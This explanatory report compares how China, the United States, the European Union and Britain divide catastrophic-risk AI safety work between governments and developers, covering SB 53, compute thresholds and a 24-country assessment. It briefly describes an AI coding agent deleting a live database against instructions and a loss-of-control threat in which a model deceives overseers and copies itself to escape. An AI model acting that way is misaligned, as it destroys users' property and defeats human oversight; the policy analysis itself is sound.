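# How China, the United States, the European Union and Britain divide AI safety between state and industry

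## What is there to divide between governments and AI developers?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, error or unintended behaviour. The most capable general-purpose models can write software, answer hard questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The few companies that train models at or near that level, known as frontier developers, do most of the safety work on them. Governments have begun to take over parts of this work or to require companies to do it in particular ways, and China, the United States, the European Union and Britain have divided the work differently.

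Most AI law deals with matters such as bias, privacy and consumer protection. Catastrophic risk is a narrower category, covering the chance of harm too large for anyone to repair or compensate for, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of control over AI systems.

### The routes to catastrophe

Policymakers worry mainly about three risks. One is weapons misuse, in which a model gives expert help to someone who lacks the right training to make or release a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another is a large cyberattack, in which a model finds and exploits software weaknesses quickly and widely enough to disable hospitals, banks or power supplies. The last is loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of its developer or user and evades their attempts to stop it, for instance by deceiving them or copying itself to other machines.

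Concern about these routes extends beyond the West. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, whose writing group came largely from Chinese institutions, listed loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities as the main catastrophic risks. The report added that the conditions that could trigger such events remain poorly understood, and that it did not speak for any country.

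California's legislators needed something more exact, because a legal duty has to start somewhere. Their statute of September 2025, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, contains one of the few legal definitions of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the text, gives it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to harm on one of two scales: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

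- provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

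California's threshold is far below irreparable harm, since fifty-one serious injuries would be terrible but a society recovers from them. A low threshold is defensible in a law meant to catch trouble early. The wording is narrower in other respects. It covers only harm from a single incident, which excludes damage that builds up over many small ones. On a plain reading, the second item may also exclude an attack on a power grid in which a criminal gang directs a model step by step, since humans are overseeing the conduct.

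### Seven tasks in the life of one model

Preventing or dealing with a catastrophe involves seven tasks: setting limits, assessing a model, checking that assessment, deciding whether to release it, monitoring the model in use, responding to incidents and paying for harm. An imaginary model can illustrate them.

Before a company trains what it expects to be its strongest model yet, somebody has to set limits. One limit might be that the company may not release a model able to guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen until certain safeguards are in place. The company can write such limits into a safety framework, which is its own policy on which capabilities are dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when they appear. A legislature can also write them into law. Mixtures are common. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework but lets them choose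 the thresholds in it.

During the months it takes to train a model, the company's engineers test it. They ask it questions about pathogens, let it operate in simulated computer networks and employ red teams, people who attack the model and look for ways to misuse it. Such testing is called self-assessment when a developer does it on its own model. Its obvious weakness is that the company has spent a great deal of money on the model and wants good results.

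Checking the assessment is therefore a separate task. An outside laboratory or a government body might repeat the company's tests, run its own, or review the reasoning the company used to conclude from the results that the model is safe enough. Evaluation by a government body, or by a laboratory on the government's behalf, is state testing. Checkers need access, and developers have been giving the public less information. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that companies no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of the most resource-intensive models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

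Release involves a series of decisions. The company's own staff may use the model for months before any customer sees it. This internal deployment also carries risk, since a model could evade control inside the company's network, so SB 53's definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. When the company releases the model, it can offer access through an interface while keeping the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, on its own machines. Developers released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 in Stanford HAI's count this way. The company can instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Once it does, no order from a government or the company itself will bring back every copy, so a power to halt a model, meaning legal authority to stop its training, use or release, is much more useful before publication than after.

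Someone has to monitor a model for misuse once it is deployed. A company that keeps the weights private can search its own records for a customer who is using the model to probe a water utility's systems. If the weights are published, that job falls to whoever runs a copy, and many of them will not do it.

If an AI agent built on the model breaks into a hospital's systems eight weeks after release, somebody must cut off access, return to an older version, help the hospital and tell an authority that can warn other hospitals. Countries are badly prepared to respond to such incidents. A World Internet Conference assessment of 24 countries, based on public information up to the end of August 2026, found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

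Someone also has to pay for the harm, whether the company, an insurer, the taxpayer or the patients. The prospect of paying is supposed to make a company careful beforehand, but the effect weakens when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. For example, under SB 53 a developer counts as large once its annual revenue passes $500 million, and property damage counts as catastrophic above $1 billion. A company just above the revenue threshold could therefore cause a catastrophe that cost twice its annual revenue.

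A World Internet Conference paper proposed that responsibility follow actual control over the model, access to information and ability to respond. The principle is sensible, but on its own it would give nearly all of these tasks to the developer, who knows the model best and can switch it off fastest. That is a problem because the developer also gains most from an early release. A state has less technical knowledge, but it can compel a company to act against its wishes and hold its rivals to the same rule. The national arrangements differ mostly in how much weight they give each of these facts for each task.

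### Training compute as a legal threshold

Before a government can put duties on the developers of dangerous models, it has to specify which models it means, preferably before they exist. Several governments use training compute, the total number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^26 operations, the threshold in SB 53, would take roughly 530,000 such chips running at full speed for a week, or 20,000 for half a year. Newer chips are faster, but training a model on this scale still takes a rich organisation.

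The case for using training compute as the measure rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make fewer prediction errors. Fewer errors tend to go with greater capability. Heim and Koessler added that compute is easy to calculate, that a developer can estimate it before training begins, and that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it without learning trade secrets. They also argued that compute tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small firms.

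The early estimate matters most for prevention. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the AI Office, part of the European Commission, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. The rule's explanatory recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, links this early notice to developers allocating compute in advance. A regulator who waited for test results would learn of the model much later.

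The EU's training-compute threshold is a tenth of California's. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and classes it as a model with systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it can amend the threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would grow by the tenfold difference between the two laws in about twenty months.

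President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 operations to trigger reporting to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A month later, no known model had crossed that threshold, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). The same figure later appeared in China's draft rules of October 2026, which would restrict the export of certain AI technologies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes thresholds that include 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards. These rules cover exports and do not determine which models are safe to use within China.

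Compute is still a crude proxy for danger. A small model trained on the genomes of viruses may be more worrying than a huge one trained on novels. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year, so models just under a fixed threshold can become more capable over time. Developers also refine models after the main training run, using further examples and rewards, in a process called post-training. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would, while typically using only about 1% as much compute as the main run. If so, a model just under the European threshold could perform like one just over the Californian threshold, with almost no increase in its official compute count.

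They nevertheless advised regulators to count only the main run, since the scaling laws describe that run and developers repeat post-training too often to keep measuring it. California and the EU decided to count post-training too. That now looks like the better choice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that the best scores on its capabilities index have risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training.

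A compute threshold can still be useful for deciding which models get a closer look, but compute alone is not enough for a regulator to decide whether a model may go on sale. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold: a compute threshold sorts models before anyone has tested them, a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, and a risk threshold concerns how much expected harm is acceptable.

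### Where the frontier developers are

Nearly all the companies that cross these lines are in the United States or China. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Stanford HAI's count of notable models, which includes many behind the frontier, gives a similar ranking for 2025.

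| Place | Notable AI models, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 50 |
| China | 30 |
| South Korea | 5 |
| France | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1 |

OpenAI accounted for 19 of them, Google for 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba for 11. Industry produced more than 90% of the total, so in practice a government that wants to influence frontier AI has to deal with companies rather than universities.

How far China trails the United States in AI depends on the measure. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the top American model's lead over the top Chinese one at 2.7% in March 2026, though a gap of a few per cent in scores can take months to close. The gap in revenue is clearer. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

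Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record on Epoch AI's index in March 2025, but the company belongs to Google and Epoch AI counts its models as American. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, treats DeepMind as a symbol both of British talent and of Britain's failure to compete at the frontier without American backing. Amro Awad, an engineer at the University of Oxford, reported in 2026 that foreign cloud providers also own and operate the overwhelming share of the large computing facilities in Britain. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) therefore recommended that Britain aim to lead the countries behind the United States and China.

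Geography limits what each government can do, regardless of its laws. The United States and China can send officials to the building where a training run is taking place. The European Union has real leverage over foreign companies that want European customers, but very little over a model that its developer uses only at home. Britain has a smaller market and depends more on the goodwill of developers.

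### Four arrangements and their labels

In China, developers file a model and a security assessment with the authorities before offering the model to the public. In the United States, developers carry out most of the seven tasks themselves, under disclosure laws in a few states and the threat of lawsuits. The European Union has set out developers' duties in a single statute, the AI Act, and made the Commission responsible for enforcing them for the most capable models. In Britain, a government institute tests frontier models by agreement with the developers because it has no legal power to demand access.

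Sentences like these help tell the cases apart but are unreliable for much else. The headline of Euronews' *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026) applies those three labels to the EU, the United States and China respectively, and none fits well. The United States is labelled with pledges, but SB 53 is a binding statute. The EU's law relies first on developers to evaluate their own models. China's draft export rules are broad but would not restrict ordinary online access to Chinese models.

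*Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) describes the European system as structured, the American as decentralised, the British as flexible and the Chinese as centralised, but its cases come from medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, financial technology and facial recognition. A country can regulate facial recognition strictly and have no safeguards for a model that helps to build a weapon, so applying these labels to catastrophic risk requires separate evidence.

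In the European Union, responsibility is also divided between the Union and its 27 member states. Al-Maamari noted concerns that national regulators differ in capacity and may enforce the AI Act unevenly. Uneven enforcement matters less for frontier models than for medical software, because the Commission itself classifies and supervises frontier models. But the division matters a good deal for the response to an incident, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. If a model helped someone attack a power grid or release a pathogen, the police, intelligence services and army that responded would answer to national governments.

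## How should a national arrangement be judged on catastrophic risk?

Catastrophic harm differs from ordinary harm in ways that change what a good national arrangement looks like.

Most safety rules come from accidents. In July 2025 an AI agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had told it to pause changes. According to the World Internet Conference, the platform then separated its development databases from its live ones, a fix that any competitor could copy. Learning from accidents fails when the first one kills thousands of people, or when a model has copied itself to machines that nobody can find. Precautions against these events have to exist beforehand, and whoever chooses them must rely on tests, near misses and argument because there is no record of past disasters.

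The judgment-proof problem also gives a company too little financial reason to delay a release when the harm could exceed what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a delay costing $2 billion would remove the danger. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the delay is worth its cost to society. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is $0.5 billion, and on money alone it should release the model without the delay. Somebody who cares about the other $950 billion of damage therefore needs a say before the release.

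Pathogens and self-copying programs can spread across borders, so every other country depends on how well the United States and China oversee their AI developers.

### Eight criteria

The criteria below follow from these differences and concern what an arrangement can do about a dangerous model, regardless of how many laws and agencies it has.

1. Sight of models. Someone independent of the developer knows about a potentially dangerous model before release and while the company's own staff are using it. A duty that starts at public launch misses the whole period of internal deployment before it.
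2. Independent testing skill. People outside the company can find a dangerous capability that the company missed or played down. They need specialist staff, computing power and access to versions of the model without its safeguards, since a model's refusals can hide what it is able to do.
3. Power to halt. An identifiable body holds this power and can use it on strong evidence without waiting for proof of harm. A fine after the event does not count.
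4. Speed. The time from first warning to effective order is shorter than the time the danger needs to spread. Qi An Xin, a Chinese cybersecurity company, claimed in November 2026 that advanced models can find and weaponise network vulnerabilities in hours rather than months, as reported in The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, but even if the true figure is a week, a procedure with a month of consultation would come too late.
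5. Incident reporting. Developers have to report accidents and near misses promptly, and the authority that receives a report warns others at risk. When disasters are too rare to learn from, near misses are the closest substitute.
6. Legal reach over the developer. The country can enforce an order against the company, because the company has staff, computers or substantial revenue there.
7. Resistance to capture and to suppression of bad news. Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. A sound arrangement lets officials act against a company that the government is proud of, and lets an engineer or a junior official report a danger without risking a career.
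8. Survival of a change of government. One lapse can be enough for a catastrophe, so protection has to last through elections and changes of leader. President Biden's reporting requirement lasted about fifteen months.

### Where the criteria conflict

No country can maximise all eight at once. Speed, for instance, conflicts with resistance to capture. A minister who can stop a training run with a phone call will act faster than an agency that must consult, publish its reasons and wait for a court. But that minister can also secretly protect a favoured company.

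A government's strong power to halt AI systems can also discourage incident reports. If any report might lead the government to shut down a company's main product, staff will tend to define incidents narrowly, or to discuss them in person and write nothing down. Aviation authorities ease the same problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes. A government may even learn more under a voluntary arrangement than under a compulsory one, as long as companies cooperate.

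Relying on skilled testers creates a risk of capture, because many of the people best able to test frontier models work, or used to work, for the companies that build them. A tester who hopes for a job at a developer also has a reason to be lenient. A statute that lasts because it is hard to repeal is usually hard to update as well. If a small country insists on strict terms, developers may release their models elsewhere, leaving the country unable to examine or regulate them.

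A national arrangement should also be judged on the harm it does by halting safe models. A state that stopped every model would do well on most of the other criteria, but it would deprive people of useful software and medical research and let developers in countries with weaker oversight take the lead.

False alarms could easily outnumber true ones if dangerous models are rare. If 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones will flag 8 dangerous models and about 50 safe ones, or roughly six false alarms for each true one. If a wrongful halt costs $1 billion and a catastrophe costs $1 trillion, six wrongful halts are still worth accepting to prevent one catastrophe. But each wrongful halt makes ministers more reluctant to order another halt and gives companies a better argument for abolishing the power.

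Short, narrow orders cause less disruption. An authority might suspend outside access for two weeks, or switch off one capability, while a second team repeats the test. For dangers that are widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference recommended testing before deployment and setting thresholds in advance. It also recommended having intermediate options, such as reduced functionality and rollback, in addition to full shutdown.

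### Why testing and powers multiply

Several of the criteria form a chain. Someone has to detect the danger and tell a person who can act, and that person has to have the power to stop the model and use it in time. If any step fails, the model goes ahead. The chance that the state stops a dangerous model is therefore a product, in which each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

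P(stopped) = P(detected) × P(decision-maker told, if detected) × P(power exists and is used in time, if told)

The figures in the table are invented, and describe no real country.

| Arrangement | Danger detected | Decision-maker told | Power exists and is used in time | Model stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good testing, weak powers | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.216 |
| Weak testing, strong powers | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.216 |

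Both countries stop about one dangerous model in five, but they need different reforms. Raising the first country's last figure from 0.3 to 0.6 would double its chance of success to 0.432, while perfect testing would raise it only to 0.27. In the second country, doubling the detection rate would also double the chance of success, while perfect powers would raise it only to 0.24. A government that is proud of its testers may be tempted to hire more of them when it needs a law instead.

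The developer's own safeguards add a second chain. If the company also had a 0.216 chance of stopping the model, and the two chains were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be about 0.385. But the chains are seldom independent. If the state only reads the company's test results, a danger the company missed will get past both. This is a strong reason for officials to run different tests rather than only check the company's results.

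The product leaves out false alarms, so a higher product is not always better. It also doesn't reflect that when a government changes one of the three probabilities, it often shifts another. Harsher powers might raise the last probability but lower the middle one, because companies would volunteer less.

### An assessment of 24 countries

Nobody has measured these probabilities for any country. The nearest published evidence is a World Internet Conference report of November 2026, which assessed 24 countries, including China, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The researchers used public sources to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether regulators have suspended or restricted an AI system since 2024. Laws and institutions counted if they existed on 31 August 2026, while records of enforcement and exercises had to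 be from January 2024 or later.

The 130 facts feed into 22 indicators. On each indicator, a country gets a tier of S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest, depending on which key facts are present, not how many. The researchers described tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They published no overall country scores or ranking, and they warned against reading the results as a judgment on any country.

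Sixteen of the 24 countries reached one of the top two tiers for setting and updating standards, but only five did for controls on deployment and six for incident reporting. The indicators match the eight criteria only approximately, and the assessment does not cover some of the criteria.

| Criterion | Nearest indicator | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of models | Registration, auditing and anomaly detection | 6 of 24 |
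| Independent testing skill | Red teaming and system-level evaluation | Fewer than 40% |
| Power to halt | Risk mitigation and deployment control | 5 of 24 |
| Speed | None | – |
| Incident reporting | Incident reporting and near-miss sharing | 6 of 24 |
| Legal reach | Certification, disputes and cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30% |
| Resistance to capture and suppression | None | – |
| Survival of a change of government | None | – |

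To reach tier A for deployment controls, a country needs arrangements for suspending or withdrawing a system and a record of having suspended, withdrawn or restricted one. Decisions by data-protection and consumer authorities count as regulatory action, so an order against a chatbot over privacy could apparently help a country qualify. Such an order shows that officials can stop a product, but it does not show whether they could stop a training run at a national champion.

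Incident reporting has a similar gap, because a country can reach tier A with an official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of at least one case, even if its rules do not cover near misses. A "no" in the results means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a country is at a disadvantage if its security services test models in secret.

Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge jointly directed this largely Chinese project. The contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, which are subject to China's own rules. The project's host has high official standing; Premier Li Qiang gave the keynote speech at its summit that month, according to The Standard.

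None of this makes the counts wrong, and anyone can check them against the published criteria. It more likely influenced what the researchers chose to count. Filing, the Chinese procedure, earns credit under two indicators, although registration schemes elsewhere also qualify. The 130 facts do not include whether officials can deliver bad news or whether rules outlast a leader. A Chinese-led group would have found it awkward to grade China publicly on either.

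### Why a score for laws is not a measure of safety

A much larger index shows that a broad definition of safety can include much that has little to do with catastrophe. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) scored 135 countries out of 100, using data up to September 2025. The Canadian and British governments partly funded it. One of its five equally weighted dimensions, "Trust and Safety", covers safety and security, but also misinformation, redress and background conditions such as consumer protection and peace. Kosovo scored zero for AI policy but 25.3 for trust and safety.

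Adams and colleagues looked beyond whether a law existed. They found policies on AI safety and security in 51% of countries but government-led safety initiatives in only 36%. Across all topics, they found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a country had a policy. Much of that implementation was teaching. Seventy countries had run courses or workshops, while 28 had set up independent oversight bodies.

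The count of binding rules is harder to interpret. The EU AI Act accounted for 51 of the 76 gains in enforceable protection since the previous edition, because the researchers credited the same regulation to 21 member states across ten topics. A frontier developer with a dangerous model would still face one enforcer, the Commission.

Scoring by legal stage has the same weakness. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives a country 6 points out of 10 for adopting a general AI law and 10 for enforcing it fully. It gives 10 for a founding AI safety institute, 8 for an established one and 5 for one the country has only announced. The points do not depend on whether the institute is allowed to see an unreleased model, or on what happens after it finds a problem.

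Other national indices measure readiness for AI rather than catastrophic risk. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reproduces the International Monetary Fund's preparedness scores for 2023, with the United States at 0.771, France at 0.698 and China at 0.635, and notes that they concern readiness to adopt AI. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*, reported that the consultancy Oxford Insights ranked China 6th of 195 countries, Singapore 7th, South Korea 8th and Japan 14th. Being ready to use AI in hospitals and power stations may make a country more exposed to a catastrophe.

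The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025) has a category for existential safety, alongside research publications and patents. But the Beijing institute that helped lead the 24-country assessment also co-wrote the index, so the two are not independent.

Indices of countries also tend to leave out the companies, which do most of the safety work. Adams and colleagues excluded company conduct by design. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators but does not grade states. A country can have strong laws and careless developers, or the reverse, so neither kind of index is enough on its own to judge how likely a dangerous model is to get through the safeguards.

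Averaging adds a further distortion. The probabilities 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.67, and so do 1, 1 and 0. The second set would describe a country that finds every danger and always tells the minister but has no power to act. An index built on averages would rate the two countries alike, though the second would never stop a model.

Counting catastrophes is not enough to judge a national arrangement, because a decade without one may reflect good oversight or good luck. Governments could directly estimate how well some parts of their oversight work. They could give their testers a model with a planted dangerous ability and record how often the testers find it. They could also run unannounced exercises and measure the time from the first warning to a signed order. Joint practice of any kind is still uncommon. The World Internet Conference found relatively stable arrangements for cross-border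 warnings and exercises in 7 of its 24 countries.

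## Why do countries regulate the same danger differently?

Countries can share a law and still apply it very differently. Dutch and American law on cargo damaged at sea followed the same international convention. But a Dutch shipping representative told the American political scientist Kagan that lawyers' bills for a dispute were far higher if the cargo was in New York than if it was in Rotterdam (*What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?*, 1988).

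Scholars call a country's habitual way of making and enforcing rules its regulatory style. Kagan described three common explanations for it. Lawyers, officials and managers in different countries may think differently about law. They may face different costs, so that people sue where no cheaper remedy exists. Or powerful groups may have won procedures that suit them. Which explanation is right matters for AI because a government can change costs, but not attitudes, with one statute.

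### Negotiation in Britain, litigation in America

David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986) compared Britain and the United States, with pollution as its main case. In Kagan's summary, American statutes set detailed national limits on emissions, with fixed deadlines and penalties of up to $25,000 a day. Agencies had to publish draft rules and defend their evidence, and opponents often challenged the final rules in court. British statutes were short and broadly worded. The Alkali Inspectorate, Britain's chief air-pollution agency, usually set limits after private talks with companies' technical staff, and local officials applied controls factory by factory and almost never prosecuted.

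Vogel found no clear evidence that either Britain's or America's policies worked better, and fish returned to both the Thames and Lake Erie. American agencies had stricter rules but could not enforce them where the cost was too disruptive, so they granted extensions and exemptions. Strict rules also led to long legal fights over one hazardous substance while officials left others unregulated. No British executive Vogel interviewed could recall a demand that the company had thought unreasonable. Vogel argued that British companies complied because the demands were moderate and fitted local conditions.

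Kagan cited a similar result from John Braithwaite's 1985 study of coal mines. American inspectors imposed 140,000 fines in 1980 and mines became safer, but the British and French got comparable results by persuasion. *Controlling Chemicals* (1985), by Ronald Brickman, Sheila Jasanoff and Thomas Ilgen, compared how the United States, Britain, France and West Germany regulated toxic substances. American officials fought in public over numerical estimates of cancer risk, while European officials consulted industry and scientists more quietly. The resulting controls differed much less than the procedures.

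This is weaker support for Britain's voluntary testing of AI models than it first appears. Mistakes in regulating pollution are relatively easy to correct, because an inspector who accepts too high a limit can see the dead fish and tighten the limit the next year. Vogel also traced British cooperation to businessmen who deferred to a respected civil service, and foreign frontier developers are not in the habit of deferring to British officials.

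Jasanoff's later study of biotechnology policy, *Designs on Nature* (2005), examines how a society decides which experts to believe. It uses the term "civic epistemology" for how a public expects officials to test and justify claims to knowledge. Americans tend to trust numbers that have withstood challenges from rival experts. The British put more weight on the judgement of experienced people with a record of public service, and Germans put more on committees that represent the relevant institutions and points of view.

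Suppose a laboratory finds that a model gave useful advice on making a pathogen in 12 of 100 trials. An American developer might hire its own experts to challenge the design of the trials. British ministers might consider whether they trust the laboratory's director. German officials might want a broader committee to review the finding before acting. All three would have the same evidence but take different amounts of time to accept it.

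### Kagan's four ways of deciding

The German sociologist Max Weber expected modern law to become bureaucratic, centralised and predictable. Much of American law is nothing like that, and *Kagan the Explorer* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) identifies this mismatch as the starting point of Kagan's best-known work. Kagan sorted ways of making decisions by whether officials in a hierarchy or the parties with a stake in the result control them, and by how far formal rules and procedures bind the process.

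| | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Bureaucratic legalism: inspectors must visit every American coal mine four times a year and fine every violation they find | Expert or political judgement: the Alkali Inspectorate chooses a limit after private talks |
| Participatory | Adversarial legalism: agencies, opponents and courts fight over the dredging of a harbour | Negotiation or mediation: insurers in Rotterdam settle a cargo claim |

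Kagan uses the term adversarial legalism to describe making and enforcing policy through formal legal contest. The disputing parties, mostly through lawyers, dominate the search for arguments and evidence, according to *American Adversarialism*, a review of his book on the subject. In the harbour case, retold in a Niskanen Center essay, nobody had the authority to end the argument. One agency would accept a plan and another would reject it, and one court would overturn what another had approved.

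Institutions can move from one cell to another. The American mining law reads like bureaucratic legalism, but companies contested so many fines that the cases fully occupied 13 government lawyers and 13 judges with their staffs. Japanese regulation is more informal. *Introduction* (Kagan, 2000) summarised a set of articles that generally supported Japanese regulation's reputation for being more cooperative than American regulation.

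Kagan and Axelrad's *Regulatory Encounters* collects ten case studies of multinational companies that each did the same business in the United States and at least one other rich democracy. With some exceptions, the American operations faced much higher costs and longer delays. The studies also suggested, more tentatively, that the public often got no better protection in return. Kagan also listed reasons an agency's enforcement might change, including the seriousness of the possible harm and a recent, well-publicised catastrophe. A country's usual regulatory style may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave after an AI disaster or even a frightening near miss.

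### Markets, rights and the state

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, applied a simpler classification to digital technology. Her book *Digital Empires* (2023) describes an American market-driven model, a Chinese state-driven model and a European rights-driven model. An extract, ProMarket's *Digital Empires* (2024), calls them "varieties of digital capitalism", each with its own theory of how markets, the state and people's rights should relate. Bradford later argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire* that the choice between European and Chinese regulation was becoming the more consequential one, and that the United States would then have to join forces with Europe or accept China's growing influence.

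The classification works best if governments act on their stated ideas. Huq (2025), in a law-review article on the book, questioned this assumption for each model. Rivalry between states is an obvious alternative explanation. For example, the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which a belief in free markets does not explain.

AI policy is usually described as innovation-led in America, regulation-led in Europe and state-led in China. These labels also have a logical fault because, as Antoine and Chalmers pointed out in *How countries write their AI futures* (2026), they describe different kinds of things. "Innovation" is something AI should deliver, "regulation" is a way of governing it, and "state-led development" combines the two, so a country could be both innovation-led and regulation-led.

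Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest national AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes, including ethics, regulation, growth and public services, and then grouped similar texts. The groups did not match the three models. They grouped the American strategy with those of Britain, Bangladesh, Brazil, Italy and Sweden, China's with those of India, Japan, Estonia and Singapore, and Germany's with Saudi Arabia's. *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence* (Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster, 2022), an earlier comparison of policy documents from 22 countries and the EU, also found considerable variation in how governments approach AI.

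A strategy, however, states what a government hopes to do, and a government can praise ethics without ever stopping an AI model. The result also depends on which document is chosen. Antoine and Chalmers used the American *Action Plan* of 2025, and acknowledged that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map. Their study is a good reason not to predict a country's policy from its label, but it gives no information about enforcement.

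The term "state-driven" is also misleading because it suggests that the Chinese state acts as one. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg's *Policy Making in China* (1988) drew on research into large energy projects and found extensive bargaining below the top leaders. Ministries and provinces of equal rank could not give one another orders, so decisions needed broad agreement, and they often changed as local officials carried them out. Political scientists call this combination of central rule and divided offices fragmented authoritarianism.

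Research on Chinese environmental law describes a related pattern called campaign-style enforcement. Routine enforcement is often weak, partly because local officials want the jobs and taxes companies bring. Then national leaders declare a problem urgent, and inspectors arrive in large numbers and punish firms quickly. After some months, officials turn to other problems. China's technology companies went through something similar. After years of light oversight, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale in November 2020, days before trading was due to begin, and fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April. By 2023 officials were reassuring the same industry. Campaigns can meet the criterion of speed very well, but only after something triggers them.

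### Do national styles last?

Vogel later argued that Europe had replaced the United States as the stricter regulator around 1990, in *The Politics of Precaution* (The Regulatory Review, 2012), a summary of his book. In the late 1970s, the United States banned all non-essential uses of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, while most European governments declined to act for lack of evidence, according to The Regulatory Review's *When It Comes to Regulation, Europe is the New United States*. After 1990, Europe banned hormones in beef, restricted genetically modified crops and adopted the more comprehensive law on chemicals.

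Vogel gave three causes. First, European voters became alarmed about risks more often than American voters did. Second, American parties split over regulation, while right-of-centre politicians in Europe often still supported it. Third, the two sides came to fear different mistakes. American procedures reduced false alarms by demanding more evidence of danger before an agency could act. Europe's precautionary principle reduces missed dangers by letting officials restrict a technology while its risks are still uncertain. *The new politics of risk regulation in Europe* (2001) describes European regulation as having become politicised, contentious and suspicious of science, much like American regulation of the 1970s.

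Vogel studied famous cases, which may be misleading, so Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) used a random sample in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They collected 2,878 risks from the research literature, chose 100 at random, and judged whether Europe or the United States had stricter rules for each risk in each year from 1970 to 2004. They scored each year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 for a tie or an unclear case. *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), a book by an overlapping group, included a version of this study along with a dozen case studies.

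| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks |
|---|---|
| Both sides equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another complex pattern | 12 |

The average over all risks and years was −0.02, or +0.04 when the researchers gave more weight to the scores they were surer of. Neither differed significantly from zero. European rules did become slightly stricter relative to American ones after 1990. If a move between a tie and one side's lead counts as one point and a full reversal as two, the shifts towards Europe total 26 points and those towards the United States 15. Over 100 risks, the difference averages 0.11 per risk on a scale from −1 to +1. Only five risks switched from stricter American rules to stricter European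 ones.

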